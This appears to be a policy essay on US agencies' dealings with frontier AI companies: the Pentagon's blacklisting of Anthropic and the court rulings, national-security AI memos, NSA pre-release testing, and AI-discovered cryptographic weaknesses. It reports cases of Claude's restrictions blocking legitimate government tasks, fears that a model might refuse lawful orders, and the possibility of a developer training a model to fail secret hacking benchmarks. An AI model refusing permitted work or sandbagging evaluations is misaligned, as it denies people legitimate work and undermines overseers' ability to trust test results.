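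By then the government had largely conceded. President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the arms list in 1996, and in January 2000 new rules let companies export mass-market products with keys of any length after a one-time review. The court cases added to the pressure, but foreign competition probably mattered more. Johnson cites a March 1994 study that counted 1,952 encryption products across 33 countries, so the controls were costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from foreigners.

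### Access through companies

During these public disputes, the agencies were also gaining access in secret. From 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to more than 100 governments. The Washington Post and two European broadcasters revealed the full story only in 2020. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a project that worked, in part, to influence the design of commercial products.

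Compulsion was more effective against internet companies than against mathematicians. PRISM, the collection from internet companies that now runs under Section 702, began under an earlier law, the Protect America Act of 2007. Yahoo resisted its orders, arguing that they were unconstitutional. The surveillance court ruled against it. In May 2008, according to ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government*, the government threatened the company with a fine of $250,000 a day that would double every week. After 12 weeks the total would have been:

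$1.75 million × (2¹² − 1) ≈ $7.2 billion

That was about Yahoo's revenue for the year. Feeney (2014) reports in *Yahoo faced huge fines for ignoring government data demands* that the company began supplying data. Yahoo lost its appeal in August 2008. A public version of the ruling followed in January 2009, according to ODNI (2014), but it left out Yahoo's name, and the government did not release most of the case file until 2014.

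Secrecy made a large difference. Hellman had found that researchers could win as long as the argument was public, because newspapers sympathised with them and cared about free speech. Yahoo had a legal argument at least as serious, but it couldn't tell its customers or the press about the dispute. It also had offices, revenue and customers' data in the United States, so it had far more to lose by refusing than a professor did by publishing a paper.

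### In-Q-Tel

The CIA founded In-Q-Tel in 1999 because start-ups were producing useful software faster than the agency's usual contractors, and many of those start-ups had no interest in government work. In-Q-Tel is legally an independent non-profit, but it invests government money. Its staff find out what the agencies need, look for a young company with a product close to that, and typically buy a small stake and pay the company to adapt the product.

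In 2003 In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm funded by the CIA, invested in Keyhole, whose mapping software the American military soon used in Iraq. Google bought Keyhole the following year and turned its product into Google Earth. In-Q-Tel was also an early investor in Palantir, which sells data analysis software to intelligence agencies. These investments give the CIA an early look at a technology and some influence over its design, but not control. The sums are also small, often a few million dollars or less, which can change a start-up's plans but not those of a company building frontier AI.

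### How far the precedent carries over to AI

The agencies usually tried persuasion before law, as they did with IBM and AT&T, and they sought secret access throughout. The main exception came in 1978, when Inman backed a secrecy order and a new law before he had won over the researchers. Persuasion also worked better when backed by a legal threat. AT&T, for example, could have kept its original phone device but would have struggled to sell it abroad.

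Frontier AI is easier to control than a mathematical idea. The inventors of RSA offered their paper to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it. Training a frontier model takes vast computing sites that are hard to hide, and only a few companies can afford them. Most of these companies keep their weights secret for commercial reasons, so they may partly support an agency that wants a model kept from the public. The companies would also have a weaker free-speech argument than Bernstein did, because nobody can read a trillion weights and learn ideas from them as programmers can with code.

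These advantages disappear once a developer publishes a model's weights. American law also has little effect on Chinese developers, and restrictions in the United States could lead customers to switch to them, just as export rules on encryption led customers to switch to foreign suppliers.

Inman's voluntary review is the closest precedent for testing AI before release. Wallerstein thought it worked because the field had only a few dozen researchers, the NSA understood their work, and few papers caused problems, conditions that rarely apply elsewhere. Reviewing frontier models is also practical because few companies develop them. But every new frontier model may have dangerous abilities, whereas the NSA could let 44 of 46 papers through unchanged. The agencies also have less to offer in return, because AI companies don't depend on government grants as academics did.

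The biggest difference is that the agencies may no longer know more than the private researchers. In 1977 the NSA and GCHQ already knew much of what the academics were discovering, so they could judge which papers would do harm. In December 2026 it was Anthropic and OpenAI that told the government about weaknesses in widely used cryptography. An agency that asks them to hold back such research, as the NSA reportedly did, may need the companies to explain what there is to hide. It may also gain much less time than GCHQ's four to six years, since the two companies made their discoveries separately.

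## On whose terms do US agencies use the companies' models?

American officials and AI companies have not settled whose terms apply. In early 2026 the Department of War demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful use of its models. The company refused to drop two restrictions, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from certain government work. Officials issued the label under two laws. One federal court has struck it down under the first law, and another has upheld it under the second. Meanwhile the NSA, part of the same department, began using Anthropic's most powerful model.

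### Three kinds of access

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One reports that he described many conversations with frontier companies but did not name them. He also did not say which models the NSA uses or whether it had received an unreleased one. He said the agency has used AI for decades, but the new models' capabilities have changed its approach.

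The three arrangements that "access" could mean leave the company with very different amounts of control.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | How the company can enforce its conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A service run by the company | The company | It can refuse requests, change the model or close the account |
| A copy inside government networks | The agency or its contractor | It can rely on the contract, or withhold the next version |
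| Access for testing | Either side | It can limit the purpose and the time allowed |

Testing and use can overlap, because an agency that tests how well a model finds flaws in networks also learns about the flaws. (Testing before a model's release falls under a separate, voluntary programme.)

Claude Gov, the government's version of Anthropic's model, is a copy that runs inside government networks. Once Anthropic has delivered it to the department or a main contractor, the company can't change the model, shut it down or see what users ask. A monitor gives each request a risk score, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before they approve it. Anthropic therefore relies on the contract alone to limit how the department uses Claude Gov.

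### The contracts of 2025

Judge Rita Lin set out these technical details and the history of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The two sides agree on most of the facts.

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and the Department of Defense added Claude Gov in March 2025. That July the department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic, and similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI at about the same time. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting.

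Its terms for the department were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Lin found no sign that the department saw these limits as a security risk at the time.

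In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

### What Anthropic refused, and what it offered

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for each refusal. He told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. This objection could disappear as models improve. He objected to mass surveillance, saying that AI makes possible new kinds that "existing law was not written to address". He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

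The last obstacle was reportedly the bulk data that agencies buy from brokers. According to The Atlantic, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude to analyse data on Americans, such as their search histories, movements and card payments. Anthropic refused, though it had reportedly offered to let the NSA use Claude on material collected under Section 702.

Anthropic seems to have been readier to help where there was oversight from outside the agency. The surveillance court and the Justice Department oversee Section 702, although their oversight has gaps, while no judge reviews the agencies' purchases from data brokers. The sensitivity of the data does not seem to explain the difference, because the Section 702 store contains the text of private messages, including many from Americans, while anyone with enough money can buy the brokers' files.

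### From negotiation to blacklisting

On January 9, 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier could hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the language.

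He said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to the military and the second treats it as essential.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next afternoon, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

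Hegseth signed the formal decision on March 3, and Anthropic received the notice on March 4. That morning, Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei new draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but the two sides never signed it.

### The Pentagon's argument

The department's main argument is that the government, not its suppliers, should decide how agencies use the models. Congress and the courts set the limits on war and surveillance, and voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. If the law on purchased data is too weak, Congress can strengthen it. A supplier that writes its own stricter rule into a contract has in effect changed public policy on its own. Terms such as "mass surveillance" also have no settled meaning, so a company and a commander could read them differently in the middle of an operation.

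Michael cited two events as evidence of the risk. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call the company for permission whenever it needed an exception. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael concluded that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic attributed the episode to a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the blacklisting that he did not object to that use of Claude.

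The department also distrusts the judgements about acceptable behaviour that Anthropic trains into Claude, which nobody can identify by inspecting the weights. Anthropic may have no access to a copy on government machines, but the department will want the next version, which Anthropic will also train. A model could also refuse a lawful order at a critical moment without anyone at the company intervening. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, sets out the position of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

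The department's objection to a private veto is a strong reason to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else. It holds even if the company's two limits were modest, as its defenders often say, because the department objected to any such veto, however small. It is a much weaker reason to ban unrelated business between Anthropic and military contractors.

The argument also relies heavily on the word "lawful". Government lawyers are the first to decide what the law allows, sometimes in secret opinions, and agencies already believe they can buy Americans' location data without a warrant. A promise to stay within the law therefore would not have ruled out the use that Anthropic feared most. But an elected government can fairly reply that this is a complaint about the law, and that Anthropic's executives have no special authority to correct it.

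### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. On March 26, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures challenged in her court. She ruled for Anthropic on nearly every point in her final decision on August 27.

She held first that officials had punished the company for its speech, which violates the First Amendment. Much of her evidence was the officials' own words. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology" in his announcement. Michael wrote in a four-page memo, which contained the government's entire justification, that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without commenting publicly. Lin found no support for this, since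 the department had accepted the same restrictions for two years and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the penalty, and that the label did not fit the law behind it, section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The government had by then largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model (one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect), so the remaining difference was that the department did not trust Anthropic.

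The ruling left the department free to choose another supplier. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) notes that Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors.

### The appeals court's ruling

Hegseth had also labelled Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review decisions under that law. In April, the court declined to suspend the label while it considered the case. It said judges should not manage how the department obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

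On September 25 the court upheld the label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The fullest account is *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a small news site.

The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the law requires no bad motive. Anthropic argued that it could not switch off a deployed model. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version in training, and that the department could not use systems that were never updated.

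On free speech, the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. It also found that Anthropic could no longer complain about the lack of advance notice, because the department had later considered and rejected the company's objections.

The judges also relied on Claude's past behaviour, noting that its built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted done (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin had examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model can refuse legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence that the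 company would sabotage the military.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she read it as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being designated a threat. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Henderson had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach".

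Henderson warned of the main difficulty with the majority's reading. Every AI company shapes its models through training, so they all "manipulate" their products in this sense. If the definition covers them all, the secretary decides which of them gets the label. The majority accepted that, writing that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks.

### How both rulings can stand

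The two courts reviewed separate decisions under separate laws.

| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Who may pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What they may do | Sabotage or subvert a system | The same, or "manipulate" a product |
| Is a bad motive needed? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Result | Struck down, August 27 | Upheld, September 25 |

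The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech, because Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic and the appeals court found that they had not. Neither court can overrule the other, so the disagreement will last until a higher court resolves it.

For now, the surviving label keeps Claude out of the Department of War's systems and out of contractors' work on those systems. Agencies outside the department, such as the CIA, can use it because Lin blocked the president's ban. Contractors can also use it for work unrelated to the military.

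On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argued the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also complained that it had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do. The case was still open in mid-November. On November 20, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the president's side in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on, but the split vote and the conflict with Lin's ruling also make a rehearing more likely.

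### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the blacklisting. Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. Many of OpenAI's users and some of its employees also objected, and in early March its chief executive, Sam Altman, published amended terms.

These terms bar the department from intentionally using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban includes tracking people with personal data the department has bought. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under the contract without a further amendment.

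On paper, OpenAI obtained a limit on purchased data close to the one Anthropic had reportedly wanted, which makes it harder to explain the blacklisting purely as a defence of "all lawful uses". But unlike Anthropic, OpenAI accepted the department's general principle and tied its limits to existing law. The word "intentionally" in OpenAI's terms also leaves room for "incidental" surveillance of Americans, as under Section 702.

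It is unclear whether the exclusion of intelligence agencies still holds. Kosiba's remarks in August suggest that the NSA would like to end it, if it has not already done so. Defense One notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to federal customers that month through an approved enterprise service, but this doesn't show that the NSA was one of those customers. From the start, the exclusion applied to only one contract and did not cover the CIA, which is outside the department.

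### The NSA's use of Mythos

On April 7, 2026, less than two weeks after Lin first suspended the blacklisting, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The company withheld the model from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws, and gave it to only about 40 organisations. According to Axios' *Scoop*, two sources said the NSA was using it, and one said its use was spreading within the department. At the time, the department was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security.

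The White House also wanted the model. On April 17 Amodei discussed its use in government with Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Axios reported that some officials wanted the fight to end so that they could use what Anthropic was building.

By August the NSA had won exceptions for its work with Anthropic. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reports that the agency was using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to judge how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Anthropic has also reportedly placed some of its engineers inside the agency, which would mean the NSA depended on the company's staff as well as its software.

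Lin treated the government's interest in Mythos as evidence that it did not really fear sabotage. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because an agency can sensibly experiment with a tool it doesn't fully trust, especially to learn what a rival could do with a similar one. Searching for software flaws is also less dangerous than running a weapon, because staff can check each flaw before acting on it. But these distinctions support rules that vary by use, and the department had banned Anthropic's products from all its systems.

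In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, a later version, in a dispute over export controls. The Pentagon had warned that a company might cut off the military in an emergency, but here the government's own policy interrupted the agency's work.

### The June memorandum

NSPM-11, the June memorandum that ordered the data and model exchanges, also sets general rules for using AI in national security. The White House text requires intelligence and defence agencies to adopt AI faster and to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Within 120 days, agencies had to change their buying procedures so that they could bring in new models quickly from several vendors. Officials also had to plan high-security computing centres for running them. (Other parts deal with protecting AI companies and gathering intelligence on foreign AI.)

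Agencies use several suppliers to avoid depending on any one of them. This also weakens each company's bargaining position, because an agency can reject one supplier's conditions and turn to another. This works only if the other supplier's model is about as good. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the NSA had few alternatives for finding software flaws, but OpenAI and others have since produced models with similar abilities.

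Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on. A company also may not make material changes to the system without the government's knowledge and approval. A service that the company runs fits this rule badly, and a copy of the model on government networks fits much better, because a contract can forbid the company to turn off its service but can't remove its ability to do so.

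On the facts Lin found, Claude Gov already met most of this standard. Anthropic could not alter or disable it, and the department tested each new version before using it. The memorandum doesn't contain the phrase "all lawful uses", so a company could argue that it may keep a written restriction as long as it can't enforce it by switching off the model. Officials might answer that insisting on restrictions is itself a way to "prevent use", and the text doesn't make clear which reading is right.

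The answer matters because section 3(b) requires agency heads, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. The rule also applies to subcontractors. A single refusal would probably not trigger the penalty, but nobody has defined how many would.

Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year where the relationship is necessary for national security, and must report each one to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. Permitted reasons include urgent operational needs and testing. The NSA's work with Mythos could qualify for either reason, although the government has not said whether it relies on an exception. The exceptions let officials punish a company while still using the one product they need.

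In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, two of the think tank's experts give the memorandum a mixed assessment. According to a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Council links the rule on switching off systems directly to the Anthropic dispute and sees the rule as an attempt to reduce suppliers' freedom to interrupt or change a service during a mission. Trump signed the memorandum three months after the blacklisting, which is consistent with that reading.

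EPIC is more hostile and describes the memorandum as "removing guardrails". Trump did repeal President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject, along with its guidance. A companion framework to Biden's memorandum had listed forbidden uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. Section 2(d) of the new memorandum replaces such lists with general language on civil liberties. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance, but under section 7 nobody can use the memorandum to sue the government if they fail.

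## How does the NSA test and restrain the companies' unreleased work?

The NSA also examines models that companies have not yet released. An executive order of June 2026 put the agency in charge of judging which are dangerous hacking tools, but gave it no power to block a release. That autumn, the NSA reportedly went beyond the order by asking Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their research after they found weaknesses in encryption in everyday use.

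### Executive Order 14409, step by step

When Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026, it let selected organisations use the model first so that they could repair flaws in their software. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, set up a government programme along similar lines. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to prepare these steps:

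1. Officials build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well a model can hack. They also choose the level of ability that makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on reaches that level.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, including the president's cyber and science advisers.
4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
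5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The developer can then release the model to everyone else without permission. Under section 3(c), officials can't use this part of the order to require a licence, preclearance or permit. But the order doesn't change their powers under other laws, such as export controls.

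Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* describes the government's access as lasting 30 days before a model's public release, but under the order, the period ends when the developer gives the model to its partners. The public may wait longer, because the order sets no length for the partners' early access.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the change "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. He is probably right if the government's tests run alongside the company's own. Thirty days is enough to run a prepared set of tests, but if officials found a serious problem on day 25, they could do little except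 ask the company to wait.

The order doesn't mention open-weight models, but they can qualify because the only test is a model's hacking ability. However, the programme suits developers that release a model in stages, and a developer that publishes weights gives them to everyone at once and can't take them back. Many of these developers are also foreign. Ropes & Gray, an American law firm, points out that sending a model to an American signals intelligence agency could raise national security concerns in a developer's own country. The NSA could download a Chinese open-weight model and label it after publication, but that would be too late to delay its release.

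No public record shows how many companies have joined. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, discussed the programme in August but did not say which companies were taking part, according to Defense One.

### A label that a company can't refuse

The voluntary part of the programme begins only after the NSA has made its judgement. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, objected that companies can neither see nor contest the benchmark. Breaking Defense quotes him as saying that companies can decline the programme but not the label.

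The order attaches no penalty to the label. The label might even help a company's sales, because it certifies unusual ability and another part of the order tells officials to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. The harm would come from how others use the label. An insurer might charge more to cover a business that uses a covered model, or officials might treat a company that withholds such a model as uncooperative. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes tend to become expected standards once most of an industry has joined, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure. After the blacklisting of Anthropic, no company would assume it could refuse a request from this administration without consequences.

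A developer that disagrees with the label has nowhere to appeal. The order creates no right to sue over it, and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Even the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s let authors appeal to a panel of five people, most of them not chosen by the agency.

The order's wording adds to the uncertainty. After describing the benchmark, the threshold and the sharing of results, it gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. This most naturally means that the director decides which models are covered, but Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, read it as letting the director decide when to share results with developers. If both readings are right, the same official sets the test, judges the results and decides whether the company sees them.

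Companies also have commercial worries, because taking part means giving outsiders their most valuable product before competitors have seen it. The order promises protection for confidentiality and intellectual property, and limits on how the government uses the model, but officials and developers still had to negotiate the details. Those details matter especially with the NSA, because a model good enough to worry its defenders would also be useful to its hackers. The terms determine whether the agency can also use the model freely during the month of testing.

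### Why keep the tests secret?

There are good reasons to classify a test of hacking ability. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them or accidentally include them in its training data, and either would make the score meaningless. Some tasks might involve flaws that no one has fixed yet. Publishing the threshold would show foreign governments what the NSA considers dangerous. But these reasons mainly justify keeping the tasks and answers secret. Officials could still publish the method, the kinds of ability they measure and a summary of the results, as many private testers do.

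Until June 2026 a civilian body did much of this work in public. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the American standards agency, and tests models in partnership with the leading companies. Its published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, compared them with American models and described their security weaknesses. On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. On June 26 Budd (2026) wrote to two of the president's advisers about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. He asked them to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and publish "to the extent possible".

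The letter shows that a senator from the president's party took the reports seriously, but it doesn't confirm them, because he had no source of his own. Researchers outside government could repeat CAISI's published tests and find mistakes in them. If the reports are accurate, they can't do this for evaluations that are now classified, and American businesses have lost evaluations they relied on when deciding whether a cheap Chinese model was safe to use.

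Budd praised the NSA's expertise in the same letter, and few people dispute it. The agency knows how foreign states break into networks because it watches their intrusions and carries out its own. It can also test a model against targets that no civilian laboratory has. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* describes how the agency used Mythos to probe its own classified networks. A senator's remark about the exercise then spread online as a story that an AI had hacked the NSA. The exercise is a good argument for letting the agency test models. False stories like this one tend to spread when the only account of a test is a stray remark.

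### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence. (The president prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", so official documents now refer to "SI companies".) Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic before the blacklisting. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a coordinating body that answers to Trump and his chief of staff and is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies.

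The report mentions no deadline for the force and no power to approve or block models. NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI in national security, set that autumn's 120-day deadlines, which fell the day before the announcement. A few days earlier, company executives had signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which they would largely police themselves.

The choice of Clayton matters more than the force's formal duties because it puts the official who oversees the intelligence agencies in charge of AI policy for the whole government. VandeHei infers that the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" influenced the choice, though no official told him so on the record. In December, Clayton publicly reminded the companies that they had promised in the accord to act responsibly. This is an early sign of the hardening that Ropes & Gray predicted, since an official was holding companies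 to a promise that no law had required them to make.

### What the companies found

The most important case of restraint so far concerns encryption. Computers usually begin a secure connection with public-key cryptography. The two long-established methods are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which uses points on a special kind of curve. A computer can easily jump from point to point a given number of times, but nobody knows a practical way to work out the number of jumps from only the first and last points.

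A large quantum computer could solve both problems. NIST has therefore published replacements, called post-quantum cryptography. The main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

A method can have a weakness and still be safe to use. The best published attack on the most common elliptic curves takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. The table shows how long an attack would take at 90 billion steps a second, roughly the speed of the machine that found a DES key in 1998. The lower three rows assume hypothetical shortcuts.

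| Steps needed | One machine | A million machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ (no shortcut) | 120 billion billion years | 120 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 450 billion years | 450,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | 430,000 years | 5 months |
| 2⁶⁴ | 6.5 years | 3 minutes |

An attack 268 million times faster than today's best, as in the second row, would be a major discovery but would harm no one. It would have to be about a million times faster still before a rich government could run it. Nobody outside the companies and a few governments knows where on this scale the new findings lie.

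VandeHei dates the first private conversations to the summer, when at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. He doesn't make clear whether that power would be used to carry out an attack or to let AI models keep looking for one. The first would be far more alarming, because it would mean the mathematical work was finished.

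The companies had been more open shortly before. In July Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and a cut-down version of AES. By mid-November OpenAI was restricting similar work by its own staff. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers not to use the company's AI for mathematics that might defeat encryption, because success could "melt the internet". *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays this from The Information, a technology news site.

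### The reported request

On December 3 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small, dedicated team that coordinated closely with the agency. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter and said the NSA had made the request some weeks earlier, before rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken RSA.

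It is unclear whether Chen's instruction came before or after the NSA's request. OpenAI may have been complying with the agency, or it may have already reached the same conclusion by itself.

VandeHei gave a similar account three days later. He wrote that "the Trump administration" had asked "the labs" to pause, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. He did not say which official made the request or whether the labs included Google. He reported that one motive was intelligence officials' fear that China could steal the work. His article makes it more credible that the request was made, but he named no sources and wrote after the Times had published, so the two accounts may not be fully independent.

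### A week of warnings

The public did not know about the request when the warnings began. On November 30 Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, including a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA that would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Two days later the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In its press release, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency revealed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The press release is the best evidence that the findings are real, because it is an official statement by the agency.

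The same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency said the recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In its own release, however, the NSA called the threat "significant". These descriptions can both be true because foreign agencies already record encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. An encryption method that is still safe today may therefore already be failing to protect a message that must stay secret for 20 years.

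Even specialists mistook the source of the warning because of its timing. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked it to Anthropic's lattice papers, but the companies later said that the secret findings had nothing to do with those papers. The mistake matters because the papers concern the new methods that the NSA wants everyone to adopt, while the secret findings concern the old ones. A bank that confused the two might have postponed the switch to the new methods.

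Outsiders then tried to work out which methods were affected. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and said he had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, guessed more narrowly that the common 256-bit elliptic curves were broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA might still serve for a while. He also reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers, since the NSA had announced no leap in quantum ones. According to Faisal, the Financial Times supported part of this, citing two people who said the findings did not compromise the usual form of RSA. Valsorda's guess fits the public evidence well, but neither the government nor the companies have confirmed it.

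No one outside can check the findings either. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. A result that only speeds up an attack is harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right thing, and very few can do so when the result is secret.

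By the end of the week, the vagueness had itself become a problem. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official assuring people that they didn't "need to hoard food".

### The joint statement and the NSA's answer

Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement on December 5, after consulting the government closely on what to disclose and when. In it, they neither announced a pause nor denied that anyone had asked for one. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

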